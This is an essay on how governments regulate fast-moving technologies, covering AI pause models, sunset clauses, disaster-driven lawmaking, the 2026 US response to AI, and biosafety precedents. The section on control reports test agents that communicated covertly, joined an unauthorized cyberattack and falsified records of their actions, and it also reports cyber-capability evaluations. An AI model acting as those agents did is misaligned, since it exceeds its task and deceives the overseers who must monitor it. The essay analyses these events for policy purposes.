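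*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that if the potential damage is large and proportional to a technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive technology brings larger gains, but a disaster would also do more damage. People who argue that AI is improving too fast to hold back often count only the gains. Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology at the wrong pace because they do not bear all the damage. The paper adds that the same rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, which suggests different rules for hospitals and video games.

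All this depends on how people learn about the technology, which regulators seldom know in advance. The companies best placed to find out may not tell regulators the truth if they want to continue their research. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) propose a rule meant to work reasonably well however the learning happens. It combines a fixed charge for doing risky research with a hard limit on how much a company may do. Because the company pays the charge at the start, it has no reason to continue if it becomes pessimistic about the technology. The limit restrains a company that stays too optimistic.

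### Risk ceilings and deadlines

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can honestly promise if it slows AI down. Gan considers two promises, a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a deadline for each advance. Together they guard against losing control of AI and losing the lead to a foreign rival, either of which a government might be unable to reverse.

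Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. Gan illustrates this with the AI Futures Project's judgements. The project judges that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of it in that time. It also judges that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped.

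Without any safety research, the last model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At Gan's central guess about their productivity, and with every chip devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 months. They have 30 months, including the year of permitted delay. If they were less than 57 per cent as productive as the central guess, they would not finish in time under any rule. Unless a regulator can exclude that possibility, it cannot promise both the ceiling and the deadline.

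Gan then describes a plan that would work if safety research were at least 69 per cent as productive as the central guess. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power has kept growing, development now takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 per cent productivity, the plan would leave an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

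The model is also relevant to Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the best time to begin a one-year pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. But beginning at once is nearly as good, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 45 percentage points instead of 48. The model covers only the months after AI can automate programming, so it does not show that Amodei was wrong about 2023.

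Slowing development can also increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting the computing power for development would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. The economic models of forests and pollution mostly assume that information arrives with time, whereas in Gan's model researchers have to produce it.

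Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. The 75 per cent figure is far above the medians of 5 to 10 per cent in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. Starting from a lower figure does not change the required productivity, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling to match. The model also assumes that companies obey and that somebody can measure the monthly risk, though measuring it may be very hard. Its most useful advice is probably to measure how much safety research reduces danger, since better evidence would make the promises easier to keep.

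### How sticky regulation is

Which mistake is harder to undo depends heavily on the chance of repeal, and economists often just assume a value for it. Pindyck thought governments were unlikely to be able to revise a major environmental policy often, because agreement is hard to reach, but he called it extreme to assume that they never could.

Studies differ on how long government agencies last. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 federal agencies operating in 1923, 148 still existed fifty years later. David Lewis found in 2002 that 62 per cent of the agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. Part of the difference is that Kaufman looked at organizations inside the established departments. An agency's rules can also outlast it if another agency takes them over.

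Occupational licensing is a more relevant example, and it is very hard to undo. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons searched forty years of American records and in 2015 reported only eight cases in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. In one of them, Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again thirty years later. Licensing lasts partly because licence holders gain from keeping competitors out.

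Governments do sometimes repeal large bodies of regulation, even when most of the industry opposes it, but repeal can take decades. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Forty years later, in 1978, Congress passed a law ending these controls, although most large airlines opposed it. The law also set a date for abolishing the board, which closed on schedule at the end of 1984.

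Some legislators try to avoid the problem with sunset clauses, the expiry dates that Dickinson and Frazier want in AI laws. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to apply them to its agencies, and about 35 others followed within a few years. By 1990, according to a survey by Richard Kearney, about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of staff time, and legislators seldom used the reviews to abolish anything important.

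Sunset clauses in federal laws have had mixed results. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government new surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent. It also repeatedly extended a temporary tax credit for business research, which began in 1981, before making it permanent in 2015. But it let a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004. In July 2023 it also let the government's power to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants lapse. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew that power, but one senator's objection held up the bill.

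Whether a law gets renewed seems to depend on who wants it. Security agencies wanted the surveillance powers and companies wanted the tax credit, so both laws had organized supporters when renewal came up. The weapons ban had organized opponents, who only had to stop Congress from renewing it. I don't expect this to hold every time, since these are only a handful of cases.

AI safety rules look more like the weapons ban than like barbers' licences, because they impose costs on a few rich companies while the benefits are spread across the public. They may therefore be easier to repeal than Ball fears. Governments can also soften them before they take effect, as the European Union did when it postponed some of its AI duties. Rules that large companies can afford but small competitors cannot may be harder to repeal, because the large companies could come to defend them.

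The form of a rule also affects how easily it can be undone. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, while the warning label Congress required on saccharin lasted 23 years. A government that is unsure about a rule can therefore choose a form that is easier to undo, but the rule may then disappear while people still need it.

In the worked example, which is only a rough guide, a sunset clause that removed every unneeded rule would save 1.8 compared with rules that nobody can repeal. If q is 0.3 in both periods, the clause is worth having as long as the chance that a needed rule lapses is below 64 per cent. If a catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 100, that chance would have to be below 6 per cent. Expiry dates are therefore safer for reporting duties than for rules that keep a dangerous model or pathogen contained.

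## Whether warnings come in time and governments heed them

A government that waits is counting on learning about a danger before most of the harm is done, and then acting on what it learns. Dean Ball expects both, because he thinks officials could hardly ignore a serious threat from AI. Decades of political science research on how governments respond to disasters support him only in part.

### Policy windows

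In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon studied why Congress suddenly takes up ideas it has ignored for years. He conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which he published in 1984, describes three "streams" that run mostly independently of each other.

In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix, perhaps because a statistic has changed or a bridge has collapsed. In the policy stream, specialists write, criticize and combine proposals, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The political stream consists of elections, changes of staff, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives somebody the chance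 to join the three streams.

In Kingdon's account, solutions often come before problems. His example was urban public transport, which its supporters offered as a remedy for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortages of the 1970s. People who argue for waiting assume that officials will first see the danger clearly and then work out what to do. If Kingdon is right, officials will mostly choose from proposals that specialists have already written.

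Windows for action also close quickly. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, or the event may drop out of the news before anyone has a workable proposal. gabsherm points out in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that campaigners on most issues can lose a vote and try again years later while the risk stays about the same. With AI, the risk may have grown much larger by the next attempt.

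Kingdon's theory explains past laws more easily than it predicts new ones, because after any law passes, someone can say that the streams met. But it implies that a disaster should change little where nobody has a proposal ready or the politics are hostile.

### What disasters change

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied what happens after disasters. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He called such events "potential" because many change nothing.

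*After Disaster* (1997) found that Congress discussed earthquakes and hurricanes quite differently. Geologists and engineers had organized and had proposals to promote, so hearings after earthquakes dealt with research and safer buildings. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and those hearings were mostly about relief money. A disaster can also help pass a bill that is already waiting. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989.

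A government can pass a law after a disaster without learning much from it. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and many people at first thought another bomb had caused TWA Flight 800 to explode near New York in 1996. After each disaster, commissions recommended better airport security and Congress passed legislation. Many of the weaknesses remained on 11 September 2001. Birkland later used the phrase "fantasy documents" for reports that agencies write after a disaster mainly to show that they have learned from it.

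He gave no overall failure rate, and probably no one could, because nobody has a complete list of the events that might have led to change. Researchers can count outcomes in narrower studies. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin examined American state legislatures after mass shootings and found that a shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills in the following year. It had no clear effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed, while Republican legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun controls. The party in power therefore determined what became law, and sometimes that was the opposite of what people alarmed by the shooting wanted.

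### What Congress paid for after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that it would cost the United States $16 trillion. If any event could make a government prepare for the next pandemic, COVID-19 should have.

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests, disease surveillance and protective equipment. It wanted at least $15 billion immediately, as part of a large budget bill. Negotiators cut the amount, the bill failed in the Senate, and the smaller law that replaced it in 2022 included no money for pandemics. In March 2022 the administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years, about half of one per cent of Cutler and Summers's estimate. Congress provided neither that nor the $20 billion the administration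 asked for a year later.

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022, which created a White House office for preparedness and required the Senate to confirm the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These changes cost little. In September 2023 Congress let parts of the country's main preparedness law lapse. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed ending the federal programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies, and it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

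Some of the reluctance was reasonable. Congress had already spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic, inflation was high in 2022, and Republicans wanted to know how the earlier money had been spent before they approved more. But the plan's timing probably hurt its chances of being funded as much as the reluctance did. Congress passed a $1.9 trillion relief law in March 2021, when it was willing to pay for almost anything connected with the virus, and the administration published its preparedness plan six months later. If the plan had been ready in March, Congress might have included it in the relief law.

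In November 2005, when H5N1 bird flu was killing people in Asia, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Congress provided $6.1 billion within about eight months, and H5N1 never caused a pandemic. Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed the government weeks before the request, so officials did not want to look unprepared again. Governments can therefore act on a warning before the harm occurs, at least when another disaster has just frightened them.

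Governments moved fast in 2020, as Ball says, but they did much less to prepare for the next pandemic. Preparation matters more than a fast response when a risk may do most of its damage the first time it occurs.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments began negotiating an international treaty on pandemics in December 2021, through the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's member countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

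The agreement commits countries to improve surveillance and prevention, and to help other countries make their own vaccines and drugs on terms that both sides accept. It also outlines a deal between countries that find dangerous pathogens and companies that use the samples. Companies that join would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. The text states that it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

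The Assembly postponed the hardest part, an annex that has to set out how countries will share samples and genetic sequences and what they will get in return. Poorer countries had little reason to trust a promise without those details. Negotiators were to bring the annex to the Assembly of May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only forty ratifications and still took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026, so the agreement will not bind one of the main producers of vaccines.

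A less ambitious reform moved faster. In June 2024 the same governments amended the International Health Regulations, an existing treaty on disease outbreaks, to create a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". They could use a procedure agreed on long before COVID-19, under which amendments bind every member country that doesn't object in time. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States objected.

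### Did AI abilities jump?

AI in 2026 offers a partial test of Ball's three conditions: a sudden leap in dangerous abilities, a failure of control and indifferent governments.

The best public evidence on a leap in capability comes from April 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025.

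AISI called this "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Both descriptions can be true, because steady progress on each step of a long task can produce a jump in how often the whole task is completed. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps right and has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 90 per cent, it completes the task 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, the completion rate rises to 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent it reaches 52 per cent. Real attacks are less uniform, but counting the steps a model gets right would give more warning than watching only for completed attacks, which would give little.

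Even AISI, which was measuring AI's cyber abilities, underestimated how fast they were improving. In November 2025 it thought they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend too, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's simulated attacks.

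None of this shows that a model could cause the $500 million of damage that SB 1047 would have counted as a catastrophe. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could conclude only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems once it is inside them. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* reports the sceptics' best point, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch led to no disaster. The evidence supports a rapid rise in cyber ability, with at least one surprising step, but not a leap from harmless to catastrophic. Anyone who ran the tests could see the rise.

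### Did control hold?

Ball worried least about companies that keep their models closed, since they can watch how customers use them. In July 2026 a closed model got out of control with no customer involved.

This was the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei. It happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it used only internally. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test would be scored. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined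 anyway.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though the researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI published a similar account, so the main facts are not in dispute.

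Ball listed four ways control might fail, and this incident fits none of them well. The closest is a company that guards its closed model badly, but he was thinking of outsiders who steal or misuse the model. Here the problem was the model's own behaviour during a test of how dangerous it was. By September Anthropic had disclosed four hacking incidents involving its models. The condition about control therefore has much more support than in 2024, although no model has yet escaped control and caused a catastrophe.

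The attack also shows how a company can miss a warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant, and they let the tests resume. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

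One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since several more incidents came to light within weeks. The claim is still worth taking seriously because the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. A more capable model might falsify its records well enough that its developer never notices the incident.

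### How governments responded

The remaining condition, that governments would stay indifferent for perhaps 6 to 18 months, has clearly not held in the United States. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

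Officials may have gone further in private. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. If CNBC's sources are right, this is good evidence for Ball's prediction that the executive would improvise powers in an emergency. The arrangement would also be precarious, because companies and courts cannot easily challenge unwritten rules. The administration finished a framework for testing models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

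On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies voluntarily agree to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

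The response has continued since then but has not become law. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check, but the White House has announced no penalty for missing them.

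Some of the new activity has other aims. The Justice Department announced an AI task force in November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to stop foreign governments and criminals from misusing American AI, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The administration also reportedly asked companies not to give AISI new models before release, but Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays an October Telegraph report that it had dropped the request. Washington would otherwise have cut off one of the few public sources of early warning.

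The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that the talks should help each side share methods for testing models and alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

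Ball's prediction was therefore right as he worded it, since officials noticed the danger and took some action. That isn't enough to support his conclusion, because governments can pay close attention and still not prevent a catastrophe. By early December 2026, no federal law let an American agency block a dangerous frontier model. The 18 months he allowed, counted from April 2026, end in October 2027, so Congress could still prove him right.

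### A window that opened early

Voters have made AI harder for Congress to ignore. Democrats won both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some of this concern is about electricity bills, and Congress could respond to it by regulating data centres but not the models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee leaders who are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

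Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that an earlier window for AI policy opened in late 2022 with the release of ChatGPT, before most of the dangerous abilities existed. Campaigners had to describe vivid future harms to get attention, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the biological risk from models at the time was limited. They also united their opponents, who would find it easier to organize again. Leicht thought campaigners should have used the window to build up government AI safety institutes, and saved binding rules for a time when people could see the risks.

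Events have supported this view fairly well. AISI, which the British government set up in that first window, produced the clearest public measurement of Mythos Preview. The incidents of 2026 killed no one and gave legislators concrete cases to discuss. But Leicht admitted that his argument would be weaker if AI advanced in sudden jumps with no big warning shots first, and nobody in 2024 could have known that the early incidents would be this mild.

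In a second essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects that once human-level AI is in wide use, governments will get wake-up calls about jobs, war and many other issues at the same time, and will struggle to tell which ones matter. A shock may also come too late for a government to build the capacity to respond.

### A year of lawmaking, measured in AI progress

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that a model can complete in about half of its attempts, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Recent estimates from AISI and Anthropic show this length doubling about every four months, though AISI used a stricter success rate of 80 per cent. At that rate, task length would double three times while a law took a year to pass, so models could then handle tasks eight times as long as when legislators started.

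Legislators usually allow more time before a law takes effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills on frontier AI and judges the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce secretary block dangerous models. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If the bill took a year to pass, those measures would start two and a half years from now.

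The table shows how much longer the tasks would be after each delay. The two slower rates are those AISI gave for cyber tasks in February 2026 and November 2025.

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (to pass a law) | 8 times | 6 times | 3 times |
| 18 months (to put it into effect) | 23 times | 14 times | 5 times |
| 30 months (both) | 181 times | 83 times | 13 times |

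These figures do not forecast danger. A model that can work alone for eight times as long is not eight times as harmful, and a trend measured over a few years may not last another two and a half years. AISI also warns that its undefended simulations will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, so the measurements may become less informative as they become more important. But the comparison shows that details written into a bill at the start will probably be wrong by the time it applies. That is a good reason to give an agency the power to set and update the technical rules, and to let emergency powers start early, as the SAFE AI Act does.

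### Drafts written in advance

Legislators can save some of that time by starting with a finished text. In a March 2026 report on AI crises, the London think tank Chatham House argues that crises seldom lead governments to invent new forms of governance, and that governments more often carry out existing plans.

Its main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced the ones that were destroying the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were ready, so negotiators could finish relatively quickly when the politics changed. They were also amending a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which already had meetings, funds and reporting rules.

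The example is less encouraging than it sounds, because having a draft saved time at the end but did little to bring about agreement sooner. Countries had been discussing proposals since 2009, and the draft went unadopted for about seven years. India and some of the Gulf states resisted for much of that time, and the eventual agreement was not prompted by a sudden crisis.

Chatham House draws on cases like this to set three requirements for an agreement prepared before a crisis. Governments should settle its scope, main duties and wording in advance. It should be divided into parts, so that governments can use those that suit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies should be able to enforce it, at least at first. Chatham House would leave the most contentious questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty countries give up, until governments decide to bring the agreement into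 force. The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of this approach, because the question its negotiators put off later prevented anybody from signing.

Drafts prepared in advance have shaped American law too. gabsherm describes how, after the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020, Congress drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months earlier. In 2022 it required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. But the law came 15 months after the hack became public, and the responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the rules that would put the requirement into effect. The bank rescue of 2008 was quicker. Treasury officials had sketched a plan that spring, and Congress passed a much longer version two weeks after receiving a three-page bill. The plan was to buy bad loans, but the law was broad enough to let the Treasury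 buy shares in the banks when that looked more effective.

A proposal drafted in advance can also be a bad one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the Patriot Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days later. One section let federal agents search a home and tell the owner afterwards. Congress had considered a similar power in a bill against methamphetamine in 1999 and 2000, but dropped it after civil liberties groups objected. In 2001 the power passed with hardly any debate and no expiry date. Agents made about 11,000 requests to use it in the year to September 2013, of which 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. Supporters of the earlier bill may have been pleased, but the section was a poor measure against terrorism, and Congress would probably not have passed it at a calmer time.

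As in Kingdon's public transport example, but more dangerously, an old solution was attached here to a new problem, and nobody had time to ask whether it fitted. The remedy is to publish drafts early enough for opponents to challenge them. Chatham House also recommends defining in advance what triggers any emergency powers and making their use subject to review by the courts.

Congress has a growing number of drafted AI bills to choose from. Besides the three bills, Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under this draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The July attack did far less damage, so officials would have had to convince the judge that something much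 worse was close. If Congress passed this draft in a hurry, the law might be too weak for the crisis that prompted it.

In Kingdon's terms, people now see a problem and several groups have written solutions, but political support is only partly in place. AP found no consensus in Congress on which ideas should become law or whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump has resisted binding rules and can veto any bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to overrule him.

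## Engineered pandemics: what is ready and what is not

In the 1970s, biologists restrained a technology before it had hurt anyone, which Congress has not yet done for AI. They had, or could easily get, most of what readiness requires. They knew which experiments worried them, they had precautions that would help, a single agency could enforce those precautions, and the scientists wanted them. Most measures proposed against engineered pandemics since then have lacked at least one of these.

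### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium with new genes might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

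The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end most of the pause, match the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, and keep a few kinds off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to set up committees to review the work, and a laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its grant.

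Understanding of the risk was the weakest part of readiness, because nobody knew how likely an accident was. But laboratories already had ways of containing dangerous microbes, and NIH could require them as a condition of its grants without a new law.

NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The guidelines remained in place, and NIH renamed them in 2013 to make clear that they also cover synthetic DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Their loosening is a good counterexample to Dean Ball's fear that early rules become hard to change. NIH could amend the rules without asking Congress, and the scientists burdened by them were well placed to ask for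 changes. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. If one had passed, loosening the rules would probably have taken much longer.

The rules did hinder some research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required a level of containment that hardly any American laboratory had. A rival team working with the new company Genentech used DNA made by chemists, which the guidelines restricted less, and produced human insulin first.

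Nobody can show that the pause prevented a disaster. Recombinant DNA has turned out to be safe in ordinary use, and James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called it a mistake. The better argument for the pause is that it was short and scientists did not yet know whether the technique was safe.

Asilomar is also a poor guide to deliberate harm, which the organizers left off the agenda. They were dealing with accidents in a small field where most researchers knew each other and depended on the same funder, and Berg's letter would not have stopped someone planning an attack.

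### Mirror life

The nearest modern equivalent is mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human immune systems might largely fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not infect or eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody could reverse the spread. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away.

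Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They now proposed that nobody do so, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless convincing evidence showed it would be safe. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

Sceptics replied that a mirror bacterium might starve, since it could not digest most ordinary food. The scientists had considered this in a technical report of about 300 pages, and thought the bacterium might still find enough to live on. Other researchers worried that people alarmed about mirror organisms would become alarmed about harmless mirror molecules too. People who agree that nobody should make a mirror cell still disagree about which of the earlier steps to forbid, and this has become the main practical dispute.

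Scientists discussed the warning at Asilomar in February 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting there, and then at conferences in Paris and Manchester. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year, but neither the meetings nor the recommendation placed binding requirements on laboratories.

The proposal is a strong form of precaution, which would sacrifice a lot with most technologies but sacrifices very little here. No company sells mirror bacteria, hardly anyone's career depends on them, and most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, not the bacteria. If the fear turns out to be exaggerated, researchers can start later. Unusually, the case escapes Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists can describe the harm in some detail while the technology is still easy to stop.

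Refusing to fund the project works now because it would be too expensive and difficult for anyone without a large grant. That may not be true in fifteen years. Governments would then need a law, and before writing it they would have to decide how to treat the earlier steps.

### Research on dangerous viruses

Forbidden work is much harder to define when it resembles ordinary science. Since the bird flu studies of 2011, governments have argued about experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and the United States issued another policy on them in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as writing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that institutions will be accountable for how they assess the rest.

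Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall suspects it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports both views. If a supporter of controls cannot tell what the policy forbids, the government still needs a workable definition of prohibited research. It already has the money to enforce one and, for now, the political will.

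### Gene synthesis screening

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. Gene synthesis screening means a company checks each order against lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports suspicious orders. Epstein and colleagues trace the demand for screening to 2002, when scientists in New York showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

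In 2004 Congress made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but it defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine. DNA manufacturers feared that filling an innocent order could make them accomplices. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to head off more such laws. That summer a *Guardian* reporter showed how loose the controls were by having a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

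In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards. It also wanted the government to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that met them. An official working group preferred voluntary guidance, which the government issued in 2010. Officials could update guidance more easily than a law as the science changed, and they would not need to create an agency to enforce it.

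Flexibility, the first of these reasons, is of little use if nobody has the job of revising the rule. Officials took thirteen years to update this guidance. A review that began in 2018 stopped after a few meetings and restarted in 2020, and the new version appeared in October 2023.

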